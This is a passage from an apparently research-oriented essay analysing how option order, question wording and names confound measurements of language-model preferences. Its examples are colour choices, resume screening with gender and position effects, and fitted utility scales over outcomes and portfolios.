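| Worst | second | w₂ |

If the effects simply add up, and the preference is as strong under one question as under the other, then:

preference for a = (b₁ + b₂ − w₁ − w₂) / 4

liking for the name of a = (b₁ + b₂ + w₁ + w₂) / 4

value added by coming first = (b₁ − b₂ − w₁ + w₂) / 4

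habit of answering with the first colour = (b₁ − b₂ + w₁ − w₂) / 4

Suppose the four values are 2.4, −1.6, 1.2 and −0.8. Averaged over the two orders, the model names a as the best colour 54% of the time, similar to the smaller leans in the 600-trial table. But it also names a as the worst colour 54% of the time. The formulas give 0.1 for preference and 0.3 for liking the name, so most of the apparent preference is a habit of answering with that name. Coming first adds 0.5 to a colour's value, and the habit of answering with the first colour adds another 1.5. A researcher who asked only for the best colour would measure only the sums, a preference of 0.4 and an order effect of 2.

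A limited search found no study that reversed the colour question. All 50 wordings used by Blumer and colleagues ask for the favoured item. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) traces the idea of reversing a question to the "balanced key" that Cronbach described in 1946, in which the same content appears in a positive and a negative question to show whether answers follow the content or the answer word. To test models deciding whether to use a tool, the paper replaces the usual question with three reversed ones, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" means "use it". Seven models kept the same lean, for or against acting, under all three, as expected if the lean concerned the action more than the word. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, by Zhao, Wang and Peng, includes "reversibility" among its criteria for consistent rankings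 and reports that the models tested fell short.

Reversing a question can give misleading results if it changes several things at once. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten frontier models about twenty moral dilemmas. If "do you approve?" becomes "do you oppose?", a model whose verdict stays the same has to switch from "yes" to "no", which changes both the word and its position. A single reversal therefore can't show whether an inconsistent model is biased towards a word, a position or a verdict. Huang varied these separately over 1.35 million trials and found that the largest apparent biases towards "yes" or "no" came almost entirely from words and positions. Several of the newest models looked consistent under a simple reversal but were biased towards a particular verdict. The four colour prompts avoid part of this problem because each colour keeps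 its name under both questions and appears in both positions.

They do assume that the model treats "best" and "worst" as exact opposites, which may be wrong. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes experiments with maths problems in which words such as "more" and "less" biased answers in the direction of the word used, even though the questions were logically equivalent. "Worst" might similarly make a model more likely to choose a colour with a gloomy name. Testing several reversed wordings, such as "less suitable" and "which would you rule out", would show how much the result depends on the word "worst".

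### Improving one colour slightly

Another check is to make one of the options slightly better. Suppose a model treats Gentle Coral and Buttercream Yellow as exactly equal and picks whichever is listed first only because it has to answer. A small discount on the coral paint should then break the tie, and the model should choose coral in both orders. Discounting the yellow paint instead should make it choose yellow in both.

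A small discount won't settle the choice if being first adds to a colour's value. Suppose both colours are worth 5 and the first receives a bonus of 0.2. A discount worth 0.05 raises one of them to 5.05, but the other still wins when it comes first, by 5.2 to 5.05. The check therefore distinguishes a strict tie-breaking rule from an order effect that competes with the content, but it doesn't test whether the model values the two colours equally.

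Larger discounts are another way to answer that question. In Yin and colleagues' example, option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. For a to win in both orders, it needs a discount worth more than 0.3, because it has to beat b even when b comes first. For b to win in both orders, it needs a discount worth more than 0.1. Half the difference between these thresholds is 0.1, the gap in value, and half their sum is 0.2, the bonus for coming first. With a strict tie-breaking rule and equal colours, both thresholds would be zero. Unlike repeating the same question, this method works at temperature 0. It complements the reversed question because it can't distinguish a liking for the colour from a liking for its name.

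The improvement has to affect the model's choice, and the extra words that describe it should not affect the choice by themselves. Identical options help check the first condition. If a model chooses discounted Gentle Coral over full-price Gentle Coral whichever is listed first, it evidently takes the discount into account. To control for the extra words, the other colour's description can include a phrase of the same length that states its usual price.

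If a small improvement to one colour didn't settle the model's choice, the result would still be ambiguous. Philosophers use small improvements to argue that two options can be neither equal nor better or worse than each other. For example, if a slightly higher salary doesn't decide someone between two very different careers, the careers were not exactly equal. A model that ranks two colours in none of these ways might also keep choosing by position after one of them has improved.

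The same limited search found no study that ran this check on options a model treats as equal. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has related evidence from choices between options that differ in average and variance. Position bias was concentrated in choices between options of similar utility, and it varied with the options. A strict tie-breaking rule would apply only to options of equal utility, so an effect that extends to merely similar options looks more like a bonus for position, although errors in the estimated utilities could make a tie-breaking rule hard to distinguish from a bonus.

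*Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses a design that would suit the check. It compares a fixed statement about the world with one that varies in steps, and asks the model which implied state of the world it would prefer. A paint version would keep Buttercream Yellow fixed and gradually lower the price of Gentle Coral, presenting the colours in both orders at each step, until the model chose coral in both. It would also have to swap the letters, because the study's prompts label the options A and B.

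## Resumes of matched quality and exchanged names

Two job candidates are harder to make equal than two shades of blue because their resumes differ in many ways, and their names may affect the model's choice for reasons unrelated to the job.

Yin and colleagues paired resumes of similar quality, much as they had paired colours. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave a model two different CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, asked it to choose, and then asked again with the names exchanged. Yin and colleagues' method tries to make the two resumes equal. In Rozado's, one CV may be better, but the man and the woman each have it once, so they are equally qualified across the two presentations together, though not necessarily within either one.

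### Matching resumes by tier

Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write nine series of four resumes for each of four professions: mechanical engineer, registered nurse, journalist and real estate agent. The first prompt in a series asked for a highly qualified candidate, and each later prompt asked for someone weaker than the one before. The resulting tiers were named Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. The researchers checked the tiers and picked the pairs as they had for the colours. Here, "equal" means that the two resumes in a pair answer the same prompt and neither always won.

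The researchers then replaced the personal details with those of fictional people, using four male and four female names. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager, showed it "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", and asked for only the stronger candidate's name. In the main experiment, they used every pair of same-gender names with each pair of resumes, presenting the resumes in both orders and assigning the names both ways. This gave 768 choices per model at each temperature, or 192 per tier.

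### Six hundred trials with two names

To find out whether order was hiding a preference between the resumes, Yin and colleagues ran a longer test at temperature 1. They used Ashley Williams and Emily Smith, two names between which they had found little bias. Each pair of resumes has four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resume 1, Ashley Williams | Resume 2, Emily Smith |
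| 2 | Resume 2, Emily Smith | Resume 1, Ashley Williams |
| 3 | Resume 1, Emily Smith | Resume 2, Ashley Williams |
| 4 | Resume 2, Ashley Williams | Resume 1, Emily Smith |

They ran each arrangement 150 times, for 600 choices per pair, which balances both positions and names.

In the next table, the first figure in each cell is how often the model picked the first resume in the main experiment at temperature 1. The second is how often it picked the more popular resume in the 600 trials. Asterisks mark the five leans reported as significant.

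| Tier | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% / 50% | 63% / 51% | 82% / 57%* |
| Good | 23% / 57%* | 11% / 50% | 83% / 52% |
| Mediocre | 3% / 57%* | 1% / 50% | 8% / 66%* |
| Weak | 0% / 51% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 54%* |

In the first figures, as with the colours, choices shift from the first option to the second as quality falls. In the second figures, Llama chose one Mediocre resume almost twice as often as the other. Because the names were balanced, this is good evidence of a preference between the resumes themselves, though order can override it.

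The even splits are harder to interpret because, as with the colours, a strong order effect can hide a preference. The more popular resume's share can exceed 50% by no more than the rate at which the model departs from its usual position. If a model picks the first resume 1% of the time, for example, that share can reach at most 51%. Claude's even splits in the bottom two tiers are therefore uninformative, as are GPT-4o-mini's in the Best and Weak tiers. Claude's even split in the Best tier is more informative because its order effect there was weak, so a sizeable preference would have shown.

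Three of the five significant leans, Llama's on the Mediocre and Weak pairs and GPT-4o-mini's on the Mediocre pair, are larger than this limit allows. For one Mediocre resume to reach 66%, Llama must have picked the first resume in at least 16% of the 600 trials, but it did so in only 8% of trials in the main experiment. The rates probably differ because the main experiment averages over four professions and eight names, while the longer test used one pair of resumes per tier and two names. The leans are therefore specific to those pairs and don't show how often order hides a preference between resumes in general.

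### Christopher Taylor and Andrew Harris

All the names came from lists of common white American names, which Yin and colleagues chose to avoid racial and ethnic cues. Claude 3 Haiku nonetheless picked Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials, or 64%. Each man had each resume equally often, so the resumes can't explain the difference. (The design gives only 64 trials per temperature for any two names, so the 128 probably combine two temperatures.)

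The 64% figure may understate Claude's lean toward Christopher Taylor. In the Mediocre and Weak tiers, Claude almost always chose the second candidate, so each man would have won about half of those trials. That would mean Taylor won about 78% of the trials in the other two tiers.

A lean this strong can look like a preference between resumes, most clearly when an experiment never exchanges the names, because every win for Christopher Taylor is then also a win for his resume. Exchanging the names helps, but averaging over the two assignments can still mislead. In an example from Yin and colleagues at temperature 0, resume X beats resume Y in both orders when X has the favoured name, and order decides when Y has it. X wins 100% of the time in the first comparison and 50% in the second, which averages 75%. This looks like a moderate preference for X, although the model showed no moderate preference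 in either comparison.

The log-odds model from the first section can produce this result in two ways. Suppose coming first adds 2 to a resume's score. In the first version, X's content is worth 0.5 more than Y's, and the favoured name adds 1.75 to whichever resume carries it. When X has the name, it leads by 2.25 and wins in both orders. When Y has the name, X trails by only 1.25, so whichever resume comes first wins. The model does prefer X's content, but with neutral names that preference would have been too small to change the even split. In the second version, the resumes are equal, but the name adds 2.25 to X and only 1.75 to Y, perhaps because it suits X's career better. X again wins 75% of the time, this time without any preference between the resumes. Exchanging names therefore cancels a preference for a name only if the name adds the same amount to both resumes, and at temperature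 0 it sometimes fails even then.

A difference between resumes can also be mistaken for a preference between names. When Yin and colleagues had models choose among three candidates, Claude picked Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times, compared with an expected 32 for each. But each name stayed with the same resume through all six orders of a set, so some of this gap may come from the resumes. The pairwise result for Christopher Taylor is better evidence because the names were swapped between resumes in that test.

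Even that result doesn't show that Claude rates Christopher Taylor more highly. The model answers by writing a name, and it may simply be more likely to write some names than others, as GPT-4o-mini may be with "Onyx". Asking for "Candidate 1" or "Candidate 2" instead would help separate the two explanations, though the labels might also affect the choice.

### Order compared with gender

Yin and colleagues also paired every male name with every female name, which gave 1,024 more choices per model at each temperature. They define the dominant position for each model and tier as the one the model favoured when both candidates had the same gender. In the mixed pairs at temperature 1, the candidate in that position won 92.8% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 84.3% with Claude and 86.5% with Llama. (The main text gives 72.3% for Llama, which doesn't fit the paper's table.) Women won about 55%, 59%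 and 61% of the choices, respectively. Order mattered more than gender in every tier except Claude's Best.

The same limit applies to the women's shares. In the Weak tier, they are 50% or 51% for all three models, but position determines nearly every choice there, so we can learn almost nothing about gender from them.

The first-choice rates are more useful, because the paper reports them separately for pairs with the woman first and pairs with the man first. Half the sum of their log-odds is the order effect, and half their difference is the pull towards the woman. The table gives both effects for the six cases whose rates aren't too close to 0% or 100% in both orders. A negative order effect means the model favours the second position.

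| Model and tier | First candidate chosen, woman first | First candidate chosen, man first | Women's share | Order effect | Pull towards the woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Good | 40.6% | 6.2% | 67% | −1.5 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Best | 75.8% | 33.6% | 71% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Good | 29.7% | 3.1% | 63% | −2.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, Best | 93.8% | 73.4% | 60% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
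| Llama 3 8B, Good | 96.1% | 60.9% | 68% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, Mediocre | 28.9% | 0.8% | 64% | −2.9 | 2.0 |

Claude's lean towards women grows in log-odds from the Best tier to the Good tier. The share of choices favouring women falls from 71% to 63% only because the order effect hides more of that lean. These estimates are rough, since each percentage comes from 128 choices, and Llama's 0.8% is a single choice. They also pool different resumes and names, and the researchers did not try to separate a lean towards women from a lean towards the four women's names they used. Still, the gap between the order and gender effects is smaller than the raw shares suggest, especially for Llama's Good resumes.

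In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models resumes with known differences in qualifications and also found that presentation order significantly changed which resume a model selected. They found little or no bias from names that signal race, ethnicity or caste. They also cite Vohra and Ravikiran's audit of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which ties and order preferences rivalled the demographic effects the audit was designed to measure.

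### Exchanging a man's name and a woman's

Rozado's experiment is much broader. Thirteen models wrote 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions for 70 professions. For each job description, each of 22 models chose twice between two CVs for that profession, with the names exchanged the second time. This gave 30,690 valid choices.

The 22 models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and every model favoured women. Women were picked more often than men in all 70 professions, though the difference was not significant for carpenters. When the CVs also stated each candidate's gender, the women's share rose to 58.9%. Adding pronouns to one candidate's name ("he/him" for men, "she/her" for women) raised that candidate's chances slightly, to 53.0%, for both men and women.

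The gender lean is an average over pairs, so it reveals little about how often a name decided the choice. A model that picks the same CV both times, because of its quality or its position, has chosen one woman and one man, so only pairs in which the model follows the name can move the average. An overall share of 56.9% means that models chose the woman both times more often than the man both times, by 13.8 percentage points. Names could have decided as few as about 14% of pairs, if no model ever chose the man both times, or as many as all of them, if models chose the woman in 57% and the man in 43%. Counting the outcomes pair by pair would give the actual share.

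The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Of the 22 models, 21 significantly favoured the first candidate, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second. As Rozado describes the procedure, the second presentation swaps the names but leaves the CVs in the same order. A model that picks the first CV both times may therefore be responding to its content or its position, and only the average over many randomly drawn pairs shows that position matters. The experiment can't separate ties from distortions in individual pairs, because that requires showing the same two CVs in both orders.

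The lean towards the first candidate also fits Yin and colleagues' results for different quality tiers. The CVs here were strong, averaging more than 8.6 out of 10 when the models rated them one at a time, where 9 means "excellent". All three models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured the first of two strong resumes. Weaker CVs might have produced a lean towards the second.

### Candidate A

Rozado next replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. The models picked Candidate A 52.3% of the time. Twelve of them significantly favoured A, and two favoured B.

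Because A was always the man, these results would look like a small bias towards men if sorted by the hidden gender. But the models couldn't know anyone's gender, since the prompts that produced the CVs had ruled out names and gender cues. In a further run, Rozado alternated which gender received which label, and none of the 22 models favoured either gender. This confirms that the names had caused the lean towards women. Women and men now benefited equally often from the label "Candidate A", so its effect no longer appeared as a gender difference. An employer who masks names with these labels still gives an advantage to whoever is labelled A.

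### Whether gender breaks ties or changes the ranking

A model might use gender only to break ties between CVs it rates as equal. Or it might add a small bonus to a woman's rating, so that she can beat a man with a slightly better CV. Both would give women the same 57% of choices. Suppose the model sees 100 pairs of CVs, each twice with the names exchanged, and position has no effect. If 14 pairs are exact ties that the model settles in the woman's favour, and the better CV wins in the other 86, women get 57% of the choices. They also get 57% if there are no exact ties but the gap in quality is smaller than the bonus in 14 pairs. The woman has the weaker CV in one of the two presentations of each of those 14 pairs, so the model picks the weaker candidate in 7% of its choices.

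Rozado notes that the CVs were closely matched and that the experiment doesn't show what happens when candidates differ more. If the lean disappeared as the gap in quality grew, the result would fit both tie-breaking and a distorted preference, because a large enough gap would also outweigh a bonus. Pairs with a small but definite gap would be more useful for telling the two apart.

The scores for single CVs seem to suggest that gender acts as a tie-breaker, but they could also explain part of the lean towards women. The preprint of the study, *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025), gives an average of 8.65 for women and 8.61 for men, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations. A model that hardly rates women higher but often picks them in a comparison could be using gender to settle close calls. However, even a negligible lead in score can decide a comparison.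 If a model always chose the higher-scoring CV, and the differences in score followed a bell curve, this gap would give women up to about 54% of the choices, which would account for about half of the lean.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, provide stronger evidence against a pure tie-breaker. They took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, changed the names and pronouns, and had eight models rate each version alone, from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher, even though there was no second candidate to tie with. Tie-breaking is still possible for some applications, because with only five scores available, a model may have to choose between two that fit equally well, such as a 4 and a 5.

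Rozado also found that models were more likely to choose the woman in professions with more women (a correlation of 0.48). A rule of picking the woman when in doubt doesn't predict this unless the models are in doubt more often in those professions. It looks more as if the models treat a woman's name as weak evidence that the candidate suits the job, in addition to a general lean towards women.

The 2026 paper *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* put different names on identical resumes. It found that models were more likely to hire candidates with women's names and judged them more qualified, but recommended lower pay for them. Neither a single tie-breaking rule nor a uniform preference for women explains both the hiring and the pay results.

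### Asking whom to promote and whom to lay off

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) extends the name swap to 24 decisions, half good for the person chosen and half bad, but doesn't add a test with equally qualified candidates. The two documents in each pair still differ, and equality again holds only after the names have been swapped.

It adds something close to the reversed question that would help with the colours. Across 20 models, women won 56.4% of the favourable decisions, such as promotions, university places and mortgages. For unfavourable ones, such as layoffs, evictions and deportations, the models named the woman 48.7% of the time. That figure should have been about 44% if the models only preferred women, or about 56% if they only had a habit of naming the woman. The result lies in between, and the formulas for the best and worst colours give a preference of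 0.15 in log-odds and a habit of 0.10. This is only a rough split, because a layoff is not the exact opposite of a promotion and the documents were different.

The first person won 57.2% of the favourable decisions, but order had much less effect, or none, on the unfavourable ones. A fixed habit of naming the first person would have affected both. Coming first therefore seems to help partly by raising the candidate's standing, which favours them in a promotion and protects them in a layoff.

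### Candidates who are equal by construction

The missing test needs pairs of candidates with the same qualifications and different demographic cues, and pairs in which one candidate is slightly better. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built both kinds of pair in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They started from a resume that met a job's requirements and had a model reword it without changing the qualifications. They then gave the two versions names or awards that signalled different groups. For the unequal pairs, they removed some required qualifications or added some preferred ones.

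This makes the candidates equal by a rule instead of by the model's own choices, so the match doesn't depend on the order effect under study. But a rewording may make one version read better. The nine models tested could decline to choose, but they did not do so reliably when the candidates were equal. They also picked some groups more often than others. For example, some models favoured Black candidates and women for software engineering jobs.

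The unequal pairs could show whether gender only breaks ties or whether the model gives women a bonus. Castleman and colleagues measure how often a model fails to choose the more qualified candidate, separately for each combination of groups. If gender only breaks ties, a less qualified woman should beat a more qualified man no more often than a less qualified man beats a more qualified woman. A bonus for women would make the first outcome more common, most of all when the candidates differ by a single qualification.

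The models' explanations do little to distinguish tie-breaking from a distorted preference. *Acmite* (2026) includes an example in which the prompt describes a man and a woman with identical interview scores and no differences relevant to the job. The model continued the story by having the committee hire the woman for her creativity and "innovative approach", neither of which was in the prompt. One sample doesn't show how common this is, but a model that invents a reason when the prompt has ruled one out will produce the same kind of explanation whether it has broken a tie or chosen the candidate with the worse CV.

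The evidence so far suggests that at least some models have a small preference, and that comparing applications adds to it. The ratings of single applications and the difference between promotions and layoffs are hard to explain with a tie-breaker alone. It is still unknown how often a model chooses a weaker CV because it has a woman's name.

### Unequal outcomes without a worse choice

Whether a model's preference for women only breaks ties matters a good deal to the employer, because a tie-breaker never makes them miss the better candidate. It matters much less to the applicants. If one man and one woman compete for each of 1,000 jobs and a model chooses at the rates in Rozado's main experiment, it hires 569 women and 431 men. Men's chances are then 76% of women's. Gaebler and colleagues describe a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that treats a ratio of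 80% or less as a particular concern. The ratio is the same whether all the extra women won ties or some of them beat a better-qualified man.

Ties may also be where most of the harm occurs. Rozado points out that employers usually narrow the field to a few finalists with similar qualifications, the same conditions as in this experiment. A rule that applies only to close calls can then decide many of the final choices, always in the same direction.

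Position bias is easier to fix than gender bias, because an employer can shuffle the order so that each applicant has the same chance of coming first. The model may still pick the weaker candidate, but no group loses out systematically. Shuffling doesn't correct gender bias, because each applicant keeps the same name in every position. Masking the names worked for the synthetic CVs, which contained no other gender cues. But when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from real applications, models could often still infer the applicant's gender, and the differences in selection rates barely changed.

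## Outcomes placed on a fitted utility scale

Yin and colleagues and Rozado built their equal options one pair at a time. Mazeika and colleagues instead placed 500 outcomes, each with a short description such as "You receive a pet parrot", on a single utility scale for each of 23 models. Two outcomes with about the same utility on a model's scale should be equal for that model, even if it was never asked to compare them.

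The order of the options still decided some choices. Yin and colleagues read such cases as a sign that order can override a weak preference, but Mazeika and colleagues read them as the models' way of expressing indifference.

### From choices to utilities

For most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues put each question to the model ten times at temperature 1, and they asked about each pair in both orders. They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve. Each outcome has its own average and its own variance, which measures how much its utility varies from draw to draw. The probability of choosing x over y is:

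Φ( (average of x − average of y) / √(variance of x + variance of y) )

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. For example, if x averages 1.0 and y averages 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.25, the number in the brackets is 0.85 and the model should choose x 80% of the time.

The fit adjusts the averages and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible. 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them, concentrating on those likely to be most informative. They then checked whether the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a cycle.

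Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into 50%, which in the formula means that x and y have the same average utility. Every "always A" pair therefore enters the fit as a tie, even if the model prefers one of the two outcomes.

### The case for indifference

In an appendix on order effects, Mazeika and colleagues give several reasons to think that these pairs really are ties. Larger models show fewer order effects, and in frontier models the remaining ones occur in pairs where the model has no confident preference. Each model also tends to lean the same way across these pairs. GPT-4o often favours "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favours "B", which is what one would expect if each had settled on a placeholder answer for questions it has no view on. ("Always A" could equally be "always the first" here.)

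The main evidence for reading "always A" as "no preference" is that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to choices averaged over both orders predicted held-out choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging. Averaging records "always A" as 50–50, which should improve the fit if the model has no preference between the two options.

In one of their examples, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. At $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it chose the car in both. GPT-4o evidently took the amount into account, so its answers at $3,000 don't show that it lacks preferences about money and cars.

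These arguments are good evidence against the stronger claim that order effects make a model's preferences meaningless, but weaker evidence that the content gap in the affected pairs is zero. In the analysis, a pair is low-confidence if the model does not pick the same outcome with high probability in both orders. Pairs with strong order effects meet this definition automatically, so finding them in the low-confidence group is little evidence of how close the two outcomes are.

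The three results in the car example also fit a wide range of values for the car. If the value of money to GPT-4o grows with the logarithm of the amount, and being option A adds the same bonus at every amount, the car could be worth anything from about $1,700 to about $5,500. If it is worth $5,000, GPT-4o prefers it to $3,000, and the order effect hides that preference.

Testing more amounts would narrow this down. Suppose GPT-4o also answered "A" in both orders at $2,000 and at $5,000. If both pairs were ties, $2,000 and $5,000 would each be worth as much as the car, and therefore as much as each other. But GPT-4o would presumably choose $5,000 over $2,000 in either order, in which case at least one of the pairs was not a tie.

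Indifference can reasonably include small gaps in utility as well as a gap of exactly zero. People can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a thousand, and a model might likewise treat any small enough gap as no gap. But a defender of the indifference hypothesis who uses the word this way accepts most of what Yin and colleagues claim, since they call a small gap that option order hides a fragile preference.

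### Why better prediction fits both accounts

Near temperature 0, a tie and a small hidden preference produce identical answers, so averaging improves the fit by the same amount in both cases.

At temperature 1, which Mazeika and colleagues used, the answers differ slightly, but averaging still helps in both cases. The table uses the log-odds model from the first section with an order effect of 2, and assumes the fitted utilities capture the content gap perfectly. Each error is the absolute difference between the share predicted from content alone and the share a researcher would observe.

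| | Tie (content gap 0) | Distortion (content gap 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a predicted from content | 50% | 62% |
| Observed share when a is first | 88% | 92% |
| Observed share when a is second | 12% | 18% |
| Average error with a single order | 38 points | 37 points |
| Observed share averaged over both orders | 50% | 55% |
| Error after averaging | 0 points | 7 points |

Averaging removes almost all of the error if tie-breaking causes it, and about four-fifths if a preference distortion does. Researchers therefore can't identify the cause from a large improvement alone, especially when they pool thousands of pairs with different gaps.

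The remaining 7 points don't settle which account is right. Averaging should leave an error only if there is a preference to compress, but utilities never predict choices perfectly, so noise in the fit could also produce an error of this size. A better comparison would add a third fit that keeps the two orders separate and estimates the order effect as an extra term. This fit should predict held-out choices between close outcomes better than averaging does if the order-decided pairs hide small preferences, but no better if they are ties.

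Mazeika and colleagues also refitted the utilities at different temperatures and found that the averages barely changed, with correlations above 0.99. These correlations don't rule out hidden preferences, even though lowering the temperature should hide more of them. A correlation over many outcomes depends mostly on the large differences, such as between saving a child and receiving a parrot, so the order of outcomes with similar utilities could change a good deal without lowering it much.

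### Order effects between options of similar utility

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* measures how close two options are without relying on whether their order changed the answer. Its models chose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk). In one type of pair, one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. In another, the higher return came with more risk. In the third, the portfolios had equal utility according to a formula fitted to the model's choices.

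Seven open-weight models, whose internal scores anyone can read, chose between the options in each pair, presented in both orders. The table shows how often they picked the same position both times and the average size of the content gap after cancelling the effect of position.

| Type of pair | Same position in both orders | Average content gap (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% | 6.1 |
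| Higher return, higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal on the fitted formula | 42% | 1.8 |

Order decides more choices as the options get closer, which both accounts predict. The last column is harder to explain by tie-breaking. In pairs that should have been equal, the average content gap was still 1.8, which would lead a model to choose one portfolio 86% of the time if order had no effect. The fitted formula evidently misses part of what drives the models' choices. However, the average includes pairs that the models decided by content, and the gaps in the order-decided pairs were probably smaller. It also pools models whose scores differ greatly in scale, so one or two models may account for much of the 1.8.

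Two outcomes can have the same fitted utility because the model is indifferent between them, or because the formula leaves out a feature that affects the model's choices. This makes it harder to use a fitted scale to find equal options.

#### What identical portfolios add

The same study also paired each of 170 portfolios with itself. GPT-4o gave the same letter about 99.5% of the time on these pairs, so it has a strong tie-breaking habit of the kind that Mazeika and colleagues attribute to it. This result supports the indifference hypothesis more than the prediction test does.

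The open-weight models allow a more direct comparison. If the order effect were a fixed bonus, it should be the same size for identical and different portfolios. The next table converts the study's index for identical portfolios into log-odds. These figures are rough because the index is an average. The last column shows how much the order effect varied between easier and harder choices among different portfolios.

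| Model | Order effect, identical portfolios | Order effect, different portfolios | Variation with difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | over 10 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 7.7 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In five of the seven models, the order effect is at least three times as large when the portfolios are identical as when they differ. A habit of choosing by position when the options are equally good can explain this difference, but a fixed bonus for position can't.

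The habit may not extend to options that are merely close. Among different portfolios, the order effect changed by less than 1 between easy and hard choices, far less than it rose for identical portfolios in the top four rows. The models may therefore be responding to the repeated text. If so, they break ties by position when the options are the same, but when the options differ, both the content and a smaller, steadier order effect influence the choice.

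When the researchers had four of the smaller models explain their reasoning before answering, the order effect in choices between different portfolios became 3 to 15 times as large. This doesn't fit the idea that models rely on position only when they haven't had time to form a preference.

### Checking small leans against other pairs

A better test of the indifference hypothesis would check whether the model's slight leanings in pairs decided mostly by order agree with its other choices. Suppose GPT-4o usually answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but picks the car slightly more often overall. If the pair is a tie, this leaning is noise and was equally likely to favour the money. If the model has a hidden preference for the car, the car should also do better than the money when each is compared with other outcomes, such as a holiday or a new computer.

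The test has four steps:

1. Find the pairs in which the model's likeliest answer is the same letter in both orders.
2. Fit the utilities again without those pairs.
3. For each omitted pair, estimate the content gap from answers at temperature 1, as half the sum of the log-odds in the two orders.
4. Count how often the content gap favours the outcome with the higher fitted utility.

If all the pairs are ties, the two should agree about half the time. With 200 pairs, ties would produce between 86 and 114 agreements 95% of the time, so 130 agreements would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The rate of agreement should also rise with the difference in fitted utility.

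Ten answers in each order, the number that Mazeika and colleagues usually collected, can be enough for this. With a content gap of 0.5 and an order effect of 2, about 22% of pairs would split evenly. Among the rest, 83% would lean toward the preferred option. With a gap of 0.1, this would fall to 58%, so detecting very small preferences would require many more pairs.

Agreement between the small leans and the fitted utilities would count against ties, but a lack of agreement would be ambiguous, because errors in the fitted utilities could also cause it. Agreement also wouldn't show that the model has preferences about the outcomes themselves. If the model tends to choose descriptions that contain the word "car", that habit would affect both the small leans and the fitted utilities. Asking which outcome the model would rather avoid would help to separate such a habit from a preference about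 outcomes.

The portfolio study includes something close to this test. Its researchers took triples of portfolios, asked about all three pairs in each, cancelled the effect of position and looked for cycles. Llama 3.1 70B picked the same position in both orders for 59% of the pairs that were equal on the fitted formula and for 15% of the pairs that traded return against risk. None of Llama's triples that the researchers could score formed a cycle, though some would have if the preferences remaining in those pairs were random. In the other six open-weight models, 95.7% to 99.4% of such triples were consistent.

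This suggests that the leans hidden by position were mostly systematic, at least in this task, though they may have been small. Portfolios are a favourable case because two numbers describe each one completely, and a model that responds smoothly to those numbers will produce consistent leans even when the leans are tiny. Outcomes such as owning a parrot have no such common measure, so the result may not carry over to them.

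### Forced choices and reworded questions

One of several objections to the utility scales in online discussion of the paper was about forced choice. Someone who rejects the premise of a question may still pick an option because they have to, so their answer is weak evidence of what they would do in a real situation. The paper's first author replied that people who are indifferent also have to pick something, and that the fitted model correctly records their choices as indifference. This reply works for people who choose at random or by position, but not for those who follow some other consistent rule, such as picking the option that sounds kinder, because the fit would record that rule as a preference.

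Critics also pointed out that order sometimes influenced the answer more than content did. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini chose between saving a person from a terminal illness and receiving $30. It had a 68% chance of taking the money when the money was listed second, and a 99.999% chance of saving the person when the person was listed second. It favoured the second option in both orders, but the options were not tied, because a tie would have given the second option the same probability each time. In log-odds, the preference for saving the person is about 5.4 and the lean towards the second option about 6.1. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders gives only a 66% chance of saving the person, which makes a strong preference look weak.

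Those figures may not be reliable. The first author found that GPT-4o-mini chose to save the person more than 95% of the time when the money was listed second. The critic's later runs ranged from choosing the money about 60% of the time to choosing the person about 90% of the time. The case shows how an order effect can hide a large preference, but not how often this happens.

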